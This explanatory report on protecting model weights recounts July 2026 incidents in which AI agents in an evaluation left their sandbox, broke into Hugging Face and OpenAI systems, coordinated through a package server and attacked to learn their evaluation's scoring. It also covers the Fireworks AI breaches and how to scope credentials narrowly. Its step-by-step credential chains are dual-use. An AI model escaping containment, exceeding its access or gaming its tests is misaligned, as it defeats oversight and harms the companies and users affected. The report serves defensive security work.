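Platforms can also expose the secrets they store. In June 2024 Hugging Face disclosed unauthorised access to the secrets of its hosted apps and told affected users to replace them. The notice did not establish that the intruder took or used every secret. In the intrusions of July 2026, attackers used exposed Hugging Face credentials.

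### How does a token differ from a role?

An administrator can look up a role in the cloud account, see its permissions and work out who can use it, even if this takes several steps. An ordinary SAS token does not identify its holder. A user delegation SAS does record who created it, but anybody could be using it.

Shared-access tokens can increase the number of effective readers. In the earlier example, 137 people could reach the weights through identities that the developer could find. If one of them posted a SAS link to a checkpoint in a chat channel with 300 members, every member could read that checkpoint, and the developer's access policies would not change. The link could also spread through a forwarded email, a notebook or a laptop backup.

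A thief who copies a role's temporary credentials has to go back for new ones when they expire. A long-lived token never requires this.

When a project ends, an administrator can delete its role, and any job that still depends on the role will fail. But deleting the project's accounts has no effect on a link signed with the storage account's key. One such link at Microsoft exposed the workstation backups of two employees, who had both left the company by September 2023. Closing their accounts would not have disabled the link, which still had 28 years left when Microsoft revoked it.

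## What did the July 2026 intrusions at Hugging Face and OpenAI show about workload credentials?

In July 2026, OpenAI models in a cybersecurity evaluation left their test environment and entered other systems, including parts of Hugging Face's production infrastructure and OpenAI's research infrastructure. The models ran as agents, which use tools and work through many steps without a person directing each one. Some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol with reduced safeguards, but an unreleased research model carried out most of the intrusion.

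The agents got much of their access from workload credentials, the keys and tokens that running programs use to identify themselves. At each company, they started from a program with a minor job and ended with administrator rights over a cluster. The companies' accounts of the intrusions do not list model weights among the things the agents took.

Hugging Face released the first public account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on 16 July and a longer timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. OpenAI published a technical report in August.

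### From one Hugging Face worker to several clusters

Hugging Face runs programs called workers that open the datasets its users upload, for instance to show the first few rows on a web page. Using access tokens that users had leaked, the agents uploaded malicious datasets that gave them control of these workers. One agent found 14 such tokens, all with write access, in a single public dataset.

By 05:04 UTC on 11 July, the agents had a worker's live credentials for Hugging Face's cloud storage, which were stored in the worker's settings. They could not run commands on any worker until eleven hours later.

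After that, according to OpenAI, they moved through a series of identities:

1. The worker. An agent ran its first command on one at 16:07 UTC on 11 July. The agents eventually controlled 41 workers.
2. The node. From the metadata service, the agents got temporary credentials for the machines that the workers ran on.
3. A service account. The agents requested tokens for Kubernetes service accounts and gained full control of at least one node.
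4. The connector. With a worker's service-account token, an agent read a stored credential for the tool that manages access to Hugging Face's clusters.
5. The clusters. The connector's credential gave administrator-level access. The agent used it to list about 54 Kubernetes destinations, and early on 12 July agents started pods in two connected clusters.

It took less than 13 hours to get from one worker to several clusters.

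trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* relays more of Hugging Face's account of step 3. The service accounts belonged to a storage driver, which is software that connects pods to stored files. The tokens lasted 24 hours, and the driver's role let it create pods anywhere in the cluster.

The driver may have needed to create some pods, but its token allowed it to create them in every namespace. Because a pod can run as any service account in its namespace, the token in effect gave access to every service account in the cluster. On an AI developer's cluster, that access would include the training and evaluation accounts and any cloud roles that let them read checkpoints.

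Step 4 depended on another excess permission. A program that displays datasets has no obvious reason to read the credential of an access-management tool.

### The agent that got no further than its node

One agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took over a worker and got its node's temporary credentials, which let it read information about that node and its pod. Kubernetes denied its requests to list more of the cluster or read the cluster's secrets (stored passwords and keys).

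So the node credentials themselves were narrow, even though other agents got from nodes to whole clusters. This is possible because a Kubernetes node has to supply its pods with tokens, so it can normally request tokens for their service accounts. If one of those accounts has broad permissions, an intruder on the node can switch to it. OpenAI doesn't say whether the agent whose request Kubernetes refused also tried this. The refusal shows that narrow permissions can block a direct request, but a more persistent agent on the same node might have found another way.

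For a developer, it therefore matters where powerful service accounts run. Suppose a cluster has 200 nodes and the evaluation system uses only five. An intruder who wants the evaluation account's token has to take over one of those five. But storage drivers usually run on every node that needs storage, so a driver's token might be available on all 200. If the driver can create pods anywhere, the intruder can use its token to reach the evaluation account too, so restricting evaluation to five nodes gives little protection.

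### How powerful was the connector?

The two companies describe the connector's access differently. OpenAI reports that its credential gave the agent "administrator-equivalent, read-only inventory access" to the cluster. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, Hugging Face found that the credential gave full administrator rights on several clusters because someone had mistakenly put the connector's account in Kubernetes' built-in group for full administrators during setup. trackr.live, also citing Hugging Face's account, reports that the agent became administrator of two clusters within one second.

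An intruder with read-only inventory access can see what is running, while a full administrator can read every secret, change permissions and start a pod under any service account.

OpenAI may have been describing what the agent first did with the credential, while Hugging Face described what the credential allowed. Hugging Face is probably the better source on the permissions because it can check its own clusters' settings, and OpenAI is better placed to know what the agents did because it has their records. The permissions matter more for judging the danger, because a different intruder could have used all of them.

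The companies' times don't quite match either. OpenAI says the agents read the connector's credential shortly before midnight, whereas noze says they gained administrator access at 22:43 UTC. If the earlier time is right, the agents gained that access about six and a half hours after their first command on a worker.

The mistake did more harm because the clusters shared the credential. If a company's ten clusters all hold the same connector credential and it works in every one, an intruder in any cluster can enter the other nine. Giving each cluster its own credential would limit the intruder's administrator rights to the cluster already entered.

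### Credentials that worked outside Hugging Face

Some of the credentials the agents stole were usable from other machines. One of Hugging Face's production secrets held 136 keys, according to trackr.live. The credentials the agents found in the cluster's secrets included a key for joining the company's private network.

They took this key at 20:18 UTC on 11 July. At 22:59 the next day, almost 27 hours later, they used it to connect a machine outside the company to Hugging Face's internal network. This got them past the network limits that protected its source code, and they downloaded four private code repositories.

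A rule that refuses requests from outside the company's network gives little protection if a thief has also copied a key to that network. A developer that relies on such a rule to protect the storage bucket that holds its model weights should therefore keep network keys away from the machines attackers are most likely to take over.

Tailscale, which makes the private-network software, says workload identity federation could have reduced the risk. With federation, a program authenticates with a short-lived token from the platform it runs on instead of a stored permanent key. A one-hour token would have expired long before the agents connected their outside machine. But the agents still controlled programs inside Hugging Face, so they might have been able to get a new one.

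The agents also found a key that Hugging Face used to sign identity tokens. They forged a token that Hugging Face's internal storage service accepted, and used signing material from the company to download a private 731-megabyte file from a user's account. The file belonged to CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, and did not contain a model, but it was as large as a model with about 365 million parameters stored at two bytes each. The agents had no permission to read the file and got it by forging an identity that did, which is the method described earlier as a possible route to weights.

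Another stolen credential let the agents write to Hugging Face's source code. They changed one private repository and triggered its automated build, which ran their code. The change never reached production.

### OpenAI's shared package-server credential

OpenAI's research jobs got their software packages from an internal Artifactory server. By design, many jobs used the same credential to access it. This probably seemed reasonable because jobs without internet access still need packages, many packages are public, and one shared credential is easier to manage than thousands.

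In late June, agents exploited a flaw in the server to turn this ordinary credential into an administrator's. Many jobs held the credential, so an agent in any of them could have started from it. OpenAI removed it from new research jobs on 5 and 6 July.

The rebuilt server still did not fully separate the jobs. It continued to give some access tokens to anonymous requesters, and these lasted a year, although the agents' later attempts to get administrator rights failed at first. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR with a researcher from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents used the server to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. They needed only the minimal permissions for installing packages, because the server did not keep its users' activity separate.

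The agents shared stolen credentials, including the 14 Hugging Face tokens, in the same way. METR estimates that about 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. A company that finds one intruder with a stolen token may have to assume that many others have it too.

#### One signing key, stolen once and used twice

On 13 July, agents copied the key that the package server used to sign its tokens, and forged an administrator token. Six days later, agents running a different unreleased model found the key and forging software in storage on the server, where the earlier agents had left them. They forged a new administrator token, and the server accepted it. OpenAI says the agents did not need to keep a hidden program on the server, because they could make a new credential at any time.

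Regular key changes would probably not have prevented this. If OpenAI had changed the key every 90 days, roughly as often as Microsoft does for its managed Kubernetes clusters, the chance of a change falling within a given six-day period would have been 6/90, or about 7%. A signing service that never releases its key would have been more effective, because the first agents could not have left a copy behind.

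### Cluster administration and 956 secrets

On 19 July the agents went beyond the package server. OpenAI lists these events:

| Time (UTC) | What the agents did |
|---|---|
| 14:43 | Took tokens for an automated build system from a worker's disk, and used cloud credentials to read 956 secrets |
| 15:59 | Gained full control of a node |
| 16:35 | Created a pod with access to its host machine, using tokens for Kubernetes' own control software |
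| Shortly after 16:35 | Used a second pod to open a copy of a node's disk |

During these events the agents became administrators of the cluster. OpenAI's responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37.

The agents read the 956 secrets more than an hour before they fully controlled the node. If those times are right, better protection of cluster-administrator rights would not have kept the secrets safe, because the agents could already use a credential with permission to read them.

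The secrets came from a cloud service that stores passwords and keys for other programs. In the network described earlier, an identity that can read such a store has an arrow to every identity whose credential is in it. OpenAI names only a few of the 956 secrets, including the package server's master keys and credentials for a security monitoring tool. It doesn't say whether any of the 956 could open a weight bucket.

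A machine that has run a model may have a checkpoint on its disk, and someone who can copy that disk doesn't need permission to read the bucket where the weights are stored. OpenAI does not say what the copied disk held.

Software flaws and excess permissions both contributed. The agents gained control of the node through a known flaw in its operating system. The software developer Simon Willison, summarising a talk that OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference, reports that they also took advantage of service accounts with too many permissions. Fixing the operating system would have closed one route, but those accounts would still have had too many permissions.

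OpenAI names least privilege, the principle that each identity should have only the permissions it needs, among the security fundamentals that "remain as vital as ever". The changes it lists for its research infrastructure mostly concern network isolation, sandboxes, security testing and monitoring, and none of them limits which service identities may read weights.

There is less independent evidence about the compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure than about the attack on Hugging Face. METR's investigation excluded the OpenAI compromise, and its investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication. OpenAI did hire outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings.

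### Locking down the checkpoints

OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents had probably broken into Hugging Face. It then restricted access to the research model behind most of the intrusion, along with related models:

- By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all jobs using this family of models and locked down the weights.
- On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model and models derived from it.
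- On 29 July, it shut down one more checkpoint from the family, which it had missed and which had seen little use.

OpenAI also moved the family's checkpoints to restricted storage, removed "available copies" from their original research locations and began rekeying the checkpoints.

The lock-down seems to have been meant to keep people and programs from running a model that had behaved dangerously, so it is not a sign that someone had stolen the weights.

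OpenAI does not explain what rekeying involved. It presumably means encrypting the checkpoints with new keys, so that identities with permission to use only the old keys can no longer read them. Disabling an old key also makes any copy still encrypted with it unreadable, even if nobody knows where that copy is. It would not protect a copy that someone had already decrypted, or weights in a running machine's memory.

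The checkpoint found on 29 July shows how hard it can be to account for every copy. OpenAI took nine days from 20 July to find it, even though only a few staff used the research model and the company was searching during a serious incident with its leadership involved. A developer with hundreds of ordinary research checkpoints, and no emergency to prompt a search, probably has a less complete list. It can't work out which identities can read the copies until it knows where they are.

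### What did the agents take?

The agents took a lot of material from the two companies, though the published lists are mostly of credentials, code and test data.

| Company | What the agents took or read | Model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Credentials for clouds, databases, code, messaging and the private network; four private code repositories; encrypted data from an internal bot; some private dataset rows and files | None listed |
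| OpenAI | 956 cloud secrets; the package server's signing key; tokens for the build system and other services | None listed |

Hugging Face said on 16 July that it had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or apps. This does not establish whether anyone read a private model. At the time, the company was still checking whether the intrusion had affected partner or customer data.

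OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected. In its report, OpenAI mentions its own model weights only when describing the lock-down, and does not say whether the agents could have read them. METR does not mention weights in the summary of its findings.

Administrator rights over a cluster may not have given access to the weights, which could have been in a separate cloud account or encrypted with a key that no program in the cluster could use. The lack of reported theft does not prove that such protections worked, because the agents had other aims, and an intruder who wanted weights might have used the same credentials differently. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the evaluation scored their answers, and OpenAI describes them as looking for solutions to their tasks.

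### How cheaply can AI find such routes?

Most of the individual mistakes at Hugging Face were ordinary. A storage driver had too many permissions, a worker could read a secret it didn't need, and someone had put an account in the wrong group. Delinea's *Every credential was a read* argues that the intrusion succeeded because finding a way to chain weaknesses together has become so easy. Delinea sells software for controlling privileged accounts, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but later test results support the claim.

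*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute on 1 December 2026, reported on the institute's hardest simulated company network, Zero Energy. The institute had not deliberately planted a way in. Both OpenAI models in the title broke into the network in every completed run, without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack on Hugging Face, failed in every attempt.

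GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, the fastest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The test was easier than a real attack in some ways, because the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a set-up error gave the model a head start.

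The result also covers more than permission errors, since an attacker can combine them with software flaws, as the agents did in July. But a model that can find an unplanned route through a well-protected network should be able to find a chain like Hugging Face's, in which each identity had permission to obtain the next. This weakens the argument that excess permissions can be left alone because a long, obscure chain is unlikely to be worth an attacker's time. A person might need weeks to trace what hundreds of service accounts can do, but an attacker with a model can afford to try many companies at $50 an attempt and give up on most of them.

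Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

Defenders can run the same searches. OpenAI is building tools that use its own models to test its research infrastructure regularly. If each search cost as little as the quickest Zero Energy run, a developer could run one every week for about $2,600 a year. Real clusters are probably larger and more expensive to search, but even at a hundred times the price, weekly searches would cost far less than training a large model. The developer would also have an advantage over an attacker because it could give the model a full list of roles and permissions at the start.

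## What changes when training or serving runs on another company's platform?

A developer that rents machines for training or inference has to give the provider some way to get the weights. It can upload a copy, or keep the weights in its own bucket and issue a credential that lets the provider's software fetch them. With managed fine-tuning, the developer uploads only examples and the provider does the training, so the new weights are created on the provider's machines.

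Training or serving a model requires loading its weights, so on another company's platform they end up on hardware that the provider controls. The customer therefore has to trust the service identities that the provider uses to load, move and back up models. The customer usually can't see these identities or find out how many people can use them.

### Where the two sets of identities meet

The customer manages one set of identities and the provider manages another. If the provider fetches the weights, the customer decides what the fetch credential can read, but the provider decides where to store that credential and which programs and staff can use it.

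| Identity | Who controls it | What it can read |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's training and evaluation roles | Customer | Checkpoints in the customer's bucket |
| Fetch credential | Customer sets its permissions, provider holds it | Whatever the customer allowed |
| Provider's schedulers, model loaders and staff accounts | Provider | Copies on the provider's machines, and anything the fetch credential opens |
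| Administrators at the company that hosts the provider's machines | Hosting company | Possibly the disks and memory of those machines |

The developer in the earlier example had 57 effective readers after it removed the experiment tracker's read access. Suppose it hires a provider where 50 engineers can change the program that loads its model. The number of effective readers rises to 107, but the developer's own access review would still show 57.

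### The Fireworks AI breaches

Fireworks AI, which ran some of Cursor's inference clusters, has more than 10,000 customers. It mainly runs open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and also offers training. Intruders got into its systems twice in October 2026.

On 6 October Fireworks discovered that someone was misusing its internal credentials. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026), drawing on the company's bulletins, reports that the intruder had read the environment variables of evaluation jobs in a limited number of customer accounts. Environment variables are settings that a program receives when it starts, and these included keys and tokens that customers had stored as secrets. Fireworks said at the time that it had no evidence of access to customers' models, datasets or inference traffic.

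That was only partly reassuring, because a stolen key can open files that Fireworks never held. If a customer had given an evaluation job a key to its own weight bucket, the intruder could have downloaded checkpoints directly from the customer's cloud account.

The second breach came through a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. Attackers hit the provider on 23 October. The next day they used it to reach those machines and ran an unauthorised workload there, which exposed more customer data (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). It isn't clear whether the data was on those machines or the workload used a service identity that could read it elsewhere.

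Fireworks published a fuller account on 9 November, after an investigation with Unit 42. The intruders had also obtained billing information, including invoices and payment histories, though Fireworks doesn't store card numbers. By mid-November the company had not explained how the intruders got its internal credentials.

#### Did the intruders get customers' weights?

Fireworks listed secrets, datasets and "incomplete model weights" among the data affected for a limited set of accounts. Published reports don't identify the models or give their number.

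"Incomplete" could mean that the checkpoints came from training runs that had not ended, or that some shards were missing. The Chinese-language report *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) translates the word as "unfinished", which suggests the first meaning. A thief could run a model from an unfinished training run, although it might perform worse than the final version. If shards were missing, the copy might be useless.

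Fireworks has not confirmed that these were fine-tuned weights, but they probably were, since nobody needs to steal an open-weight model in its original form. If they were adapters, the thief could download the matching base model for free.

Reports also differ on which breach exposed the weights. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), a Bloomberg story, links the exposure to the stolen credentials of early October. KIberblick's *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet* (2026), a German report, links it to the development machines. If Bloomberg is right, Fireworks' internal credentials could give access to customers' weights as well as their secrets.

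Fireworks blames a group that sells stolen access to language models, a business known as LLMjacking. Such a group wants keys that let its buyers run models at someone else's expense, so the weights were probably not the main target.

### What happened to Fireworks' customers

Cursor had given Fireworks an access key to a storage bucket the two companies shared. Cursor says in *An update on our recent security incident* that an attacker got this key from Fireworks and copied the bucket's contents, which were records of coding-agent sessions, mostly from 2025. A few records contained passwords or keys that nobody had removed. The attacker used these to reach some of Cursor's other tools and archived source code. On 29 October the attacker used another stolen credential to put a malicious copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension on Cursor's extension marketplace, where it stayed for about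 11 hours.

The key was read-only, so the attacker could copy the bucket's contents but not change them. Cursor lists no model weights among the stolen data. But if the key had opened the shared bucket that carried Composer 2's weight updates during training, the attacker could have copied those too.

Uber built a cloud environment for Fireworks to use. An attacker with valid Fireworks credentials read drivers' licence details there without triggering Uber's alerts. According to state notices collected in Bureau of AI's *Hackers stole data on thousands of Uber drivers* (2026), the breach affected at least 7,870 people in three states.

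Notion, which makes workspace software, used Fireworks to run open-weight models and to classify its users' AI chats. It heard about the breach on 2 November and, according to KIberblick, cut its connections and had its data at Fireworks deleted the next day. On 6 November Fireworks warned that intruders might have accessed customer data, and on 8 November it confirmed which data. Notion found chat transcripts in that data and contacted the owners of the affected workspaces, less than 1% of the total. It also switched off the feature that analysed chats and stopped serving open-weight models through Fireworks. According to *Notion Breach Fallout* (Gonzales, 2026), Notion had also reported exposed keys for other companies' services by 17 November.

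Fireworks had agreed by contract not to keep Notion's data, but Notion learned during its investigation that "data was retained from the Fireworks endpoints that we used". Fireworks maintains that its inference service keeps no data by default and was not affected, but its update doesn't address Notion's case. A rented platform may similarly fail to delete copies of a customer's weights as promised, without the customer noticing.

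#### Other platforms that hold keys

At least nine AI developer platforms, including Fireworks, disclosed incidents in October, according to *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, Wiz, 2026). The intruders searched for stored environment variables, especially those that gave access to AI models. One of the platforms, Zeabur, is closing because of its breach. Evaluation companies also hold keys to AI models. After one of these companies, Braintrust, was breached, Nudge Security's technology chief told SecurityWeek that every evaluation tool a company adopts becomes "a credential warehouse".

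### When one customer's model can reach another's

The Fireworks intruders used stolen credentials. On a shared platform, an attacker can also sign up as an ordinary customer. Providers often run many customers' models on the same machines, and an uploaded model can contain code, so the provider has to prevent that code from accessing other customers' weights.

Two Wiz researchers, Hillai Ben-Sasson and Sagi Tzadik, spent a year testing this separation at Hugging Face, Replicate and AI Core, the business-software company SAP's platform for running AI. TechTarget's *Wiz researchers hacked into leading AI infrastructure providers* (2024) reports that they reached confidential data and models across the platforms. At Hugging Face, they uploaded a malicious model that let them view and edit other customers' private models.

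Like the models that Unit 42 stole on Vertex AI, these copies were stored on the provider's side, so a victim could not have protected them by restricting access to its own bucket.

Cloud providers commonly run each customer's code in a container, which packages a program and separates it from others on the same machine. In 2025 Wiz found a critical flaw, NVIDIAScape, that let a malicious container escape this separation. According to Wiz's *AI Threat Intelligence*, many cloud companies' AI services rely on the affected tool, so the flaw put customers of many providers at risk.

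Providers fix such flaws once someone reports them, as Google did, but new ones keep appearing. In July 2026, two years after Wiz's presentation, the agents that attacked Hugging Face also got in through files that the platform opened for its users.

These attacks can be hard to notice afterwards because loading models and running training jobs are normal events on an AI platform. senyuuri points out in *Attacking Cloud Service Providers ACSP Chapter 10* that the log may record that a training job ran but not that it copied another customer's software.

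### What the customer can do alone

A customer can create a separate bucket for each provider, containing only the model that the provider will run, without optimizer state or older checkpoints. A stolen fetch credential then exposes one model instead of the whole research archive. The customer should also delete anything the provider no longer needs. Cursor's bucket, for example, still held session records from the previous year.

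A provider can fetch the 140 gigabytes of weights in a 70-billion-parameter model in about two minutes over a ten-gigabit connection, so a credential that lasts an hour is ample. If stolen, it gives a thief far less time to fetch the weights than a key that lasts a year.

How much a short-lived credential helps depends on what the thief wants. Read and McCarthy followed two stolen keys that attackers first tested within 30 minutes of the reported theft. Large-scale use of one key began four days later and reached about 800,000 model requests in 30 hours. A one-hour credential might still have worked when the attackers tested it, but it would have expired before the large-scale use began. It offers less protection against someone stealing model weights, who needs only two minutes of access.

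Short-lived credentials are also awkward for serving, because the provider's software must be able to request new ones at every restart, and an intruder who controls that software can request them too.

**Network limits.** The customer can make a credential work only from the provider's network addresses. Both keys were first misused from a home internet address, while earlier traffic had come from the breached company's infrastructure. This limit would have blocked that first misuse, and Cursor has since added more such limits. They would not stop an intruder who runs a workload on the provider's machines, as happened at Fireworks on 24 October, if those machines' addresses are approved.

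**The customer's own encryption key.** The customer can encrypt the weights in its bucket with a key it controls and give the provider's identity permission to decrypt them. Withdrawing that permission later stops further reads through the bucket but, as with OpenAI's rekeying, doesn't affect copies already decrypted. Encrypting the provider's stored copies with the customer's key would protect them if someone stole only the files, but the provider has to offer that option. The provider also has to cooperate if the customer wants to release the key only to approved software.

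The customer also has to secure any code it runs on the platform. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into a program hosted by Modal Labs, which rents out computing power for AI. Modal's technology chief told Fortune (2026) that the security flaw was in a customer's code and that Modal's own systems had none. Modal has an interest in saying so, but the explanation is plausible, since a provider can't check every program its customers upload.

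### What only the provider can do

A customer can ask for the protections below in a contract, but it can't apply them itself and usually can't check them.

| Protection | What it limits |
|---|---|
| Narrow permissions for model loaders and staff | How many customers' weights one stolen internal credential opens |
| Separation between customers' jobs | Whether one customer's code can reach another's model |
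| Separation between development and customer systems | Whether a breach like the one on 24 October reaches customer data |
| Deletion of copies after use | How much there is to steal |
| Choice and supervision of hosting companies | Who else can reach the machines |
| Prompt warnings | How long customers leave stolen credentials active |

Fireworks has worked on several of these since the breaches. According to 杨, it replaced affected credentials and service accounts, removed excess permissions, and tightened access to its networks and storage. It moved some training jobs to an isolated environment. Customers temporarily lost some functions, including batch inference and self-service upload and download of training datasets.

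Fireworks found the misuse on 6 October, and the attacker read Uber's data on 7 October. Uber heard from its provider on 9 October and cut the connection that day. A warning on 6 October might have given Uber time to disable the access before the attacker read its data.

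## How narrowly can a service identity's access be scoped?

A developer can limit what a hosting company can read by giving it a credential that lasts an hour and a bucket that holds a single model. It can restrict its own notebooks, training jobs and evaluation systems the same way. The controls range from a separate account for the weights, which administrators set up once, to credentials that software issues for each job with access to only one run's folder.

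### A separate account for the weights

The coarsest control is to keep the weights in an AWS account or Google project that holds nothing else. On AWS, a role from another account can read a bucket only if the bucket's access settings and the role's own policy both allow it. So a research role that can read every bucket in its own account, such as SageMaker's older default role, can't read the weights until the weight account's administrators grant it access.

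AWS's *Use scalable controls to help prevent access from unexpected networks* contains a policy for a bucket that belongs to a central account. The policy lets one role in each of three other accounts, including one account for machine learning, list and download files, but only over network connections that belong to one of those three accounts.

The developer also needs its own encryption key. If nobody chooses a key for a SageMaker training job, the job uses a default key, which AWS says other accounts can't use. Creating a key takes a little more work, but it lets the developer control permission to decrypt separately.

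Naming individual roles is safer than trusting a whole account. According to AWS's *AssumeRole*, a cross-account role usually trusts everyone in the other account. The research account's administrators then decide which of their users and programs can read the weights, much as they did before the move.

A separate account also doesn't control how the roles with access to it are used. If the evaluation role can read the bucket, anyone who can change the evaluation code can still get the weights. And if a job copies a checkpoint back to the research account, that account's broad roles can read the copy.

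### One identity for each kind of work

A notebook's execution role often has the broadest permissions on the platform, according to AWS's *Permissions management*, because many customers also use it to run training, data processing and model serving. Customers often split it into separate roles as they gain experience. AWS's *Identity and access management* recommends separate roles for notebooks, processing, training and serving, so that users don't get more permissions than they need.

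Each role's policy can grant only the access its work requires, and a notebook role may not need access to the bucket that holds the model weights. AWS suggests limiting a job's role to the input and output locations named in the request that starts the job.

This prevents code in a notebook from reading weights with the notebook's own credentials. That protection is lost if the notebook can pass any role to a new job, so an administrator also has to list the roles it can pass. Even that list doesn't block the start-up-script route that Grzelak found.

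AWS allows 1,000 roles per account by default and automatically approves requests for up to 10,000. A developer with five kinds of work and 50 runs could give every combination its own role and use 250 roles. With 2,500 runs, the developer would need 12,500 roles, which is too many for one account. Somebody would also have to delete the old roles.

### One folder for each run

A developer can avoid creating a role for each run, because a policy can contain a blank that AWS fills in when a job starts. AWS's *Use attribute-based access control (ABAC) for multi-tenancy training* explains how one SageMaker training role can serve many teams while keeping their files apart. Applied to training runs, it works like this:

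1. The software that creates a job adds a tag to its session, such as "run-17".
2. SageMaker passes the tag on to the job's session.
3. The role's policy allows reading only in the folder whose name matches the tag.

All 50 runs can share this role, and a job with the tag "run-17" still can't open the files of run 18.

Because the tag determines the folder, researchers who can set any tag can still read every run. Administrators can prevent this in AWS by restricting which tags each person may set.

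The sample policy needs some changes before a developer uses it for checkpoints. It lets every job list the files in all buckets, which would give an intruder a list of the models. It also lets a job write to its output folder but not read from it. That is fine for a job that only delivers results, but a training job that saves checkpoints there couldn't reload them after a crash.

Scoping access by folder name can also grant more access than intended. Google Cloud's *Credential Access Boundaries overview* gives a condition that allows access to files whose names start with "customer-a". A similar condition for "run-1" would also match run-10 to run-19, so a job meant to read one run's files could read files from eleven. Ending the prefix with a slash ("run-1/") prevents this.

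A single bucket can hold thousands of these folders, but some settings apply to the whole bucket. AWS's example is versioning, which keeps old copies of changed files. A developer that wants to keep old versions of its released models, but not of its research checkpoints, would need two buckets.

### Credentials for one job

A launcher is a program that starts jobs. It can also give each job credentials with fewer permissions than the role behind them. On AWS, when a program assumes a role, it can attach a session policy that applies only to the credentials it receives:

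session's permissions = role's permissions ∩ session policy

The credentials can do only what both the role's policy and the session policy allow, so a session policy can remove permissions but not add them. But anyone who can assume the role directly can omit the session policy and get everything the role allows, so the role should trust only the launcher.

On Google Cloud, a program gets a token for a service account and exchanges it for a second token limited to certain buckets or files. According to Google Cloud's *Create a downscoped short-lived credential*, this method works only for Cloud Storage. A job that also needs other Google services has to use separate service accounts for them. Google treats listing as an action on the bucket, so a condition that checks only file names lets a job open its shards but not list them.

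AWS also offers a ready-made service for issuing narrow credentials, described in its *S3 Access Grants concepts*. An administrator records who may read or write which bucket, folder or file. When a program requests access, the service looks for a matching grant and returns temporary credentials that cover only what the grant allows.

*Session policies for Amazon EKS Pod Identity* announces a way to attach a session policy to a Kubernetes service account in EKS, AWS's managed Kubernetes service. Every pod under that account gets the same limits, so a developer would need a separate service account for each run. AWS supports up to 5,000 links between service accounts and roles per cluster. But a pod can run as any service account in its namespace, so each run would also need its own namespace to stop researchers from using each other's service accounts.

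The table compares the main limits. The AWS figures come from its current quota pages, including AWS's *S3 Access Grants limitations*.

| Method | Narrowest access | How long it lasts | Other limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS session policy | One file | 15 minutes to 12 hours | 2,048 characters |
| AWS session policy on EKS | One file, for every pod under one service account | Until someone changes it; old permissions can last another 10 seconds | 2,048 characters; doesn't work together with session tags |
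| S3 Access Grants | One file | 15 minutes to 12 hours | 100,000 grants per account in each region, unless AWS agrees to more |
| Google's narrowed token | One file | As long as the token | 10 rules per token |
| Azure user delegation SAS | One file | Up to seven days | Can't exceed its creator's permissions |

### Reads only from named networks

A developer can also refuse reads from outside certain networks, whichever identity makes them. On AWS, programs in a company's private network can reach S3 through a gateway called a VPC endpoint, and a policy can check which endpoint a request used. An example AWS rule for a whole organisation blocks every S3 request unless it comes from the company's own addresses, through one of its endpoints, or from an AWS service.

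This stops anyone from using copied credentials outside the network, but it doesn't stop an intruder who is already inside or who, like the agents at Hugging Face, has stolen a key to the network.

The rule needs exceptions because some AWS services, such as S3 replication (which copies files between buckets), use a customer's role from AWS's own network. AWS suggests tagging these roles to exempt them. Anyone who can add the tag to another role can exempt that role too, so AWS tells customers to protect the tag from unauthorised changes.

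A company-wide rule treats a notebook and an evaluation machine the same way. To separate them, a developer can put the evaluation machine on its own network and allow reads only through that network's endpoint. AWS's *Controlling access from VPC endpoints with bucket policies* warns that a mistake in such a rule can block every connection to the bucket. A training job that crashed during the blockage couldn't restart from its checkpoint.

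AWS's *Establish permissions guardrails using data perimeters* describes network limits as a way to prevent broad unintended access, and says customers still need fine-grained permissions. A network rule alone doesn't stop a job on the right network from reading the wrong run.

### A policy for one evaluation job

Suppose an evaluation starts at 14:00 UTC on 7 December 2026, needs the checkpoints of run 17 and should finish by 18:00. The evaluation role can read every run in a bucket called example-weights, and only the launcher can assume that role. For this job, the launcher attaches the following session policy:

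```
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "s3:GetObject",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::example-weights/run-17/*",
      "Condition": {
        "StringEquals": {"aws:SourceVpce": "vpce-0abcdef1234567890"},
        "DateLessThan": {"aws:CurrentTime": "2026-12-07T18:00:00Z"}
      }
    },
    {
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "s3:ListBucket",
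      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::example-weights",
      "Condition": {
        "StringLike": {"s3:prefix": "run-17/*"}
      }
    },
    {
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "kms:Decrypt",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:kms:us-east-1:111122223333:key/KEY-ID",
      "Condition": {
        "StringEquals": {"kms:ViaService": "s3.us-east-1.amazonaws.com"}
      }
    }
  ]
}
```

| Line | What it does |
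|---|---|
| Version | Names the version of AWS's policy language, not the date of this policy |
| Statement | Begins the list of permissions |
| Effect: Allow | Permits the action that follows; the answer to anything not on the list is no |
| Action: s3:GetObject | Lets the job open files, but not write or delete them |
| Resource: …/run-17/* | Covers every file in run 17's folder and nothing else |
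| Condition | Adds tests that a request must pass |
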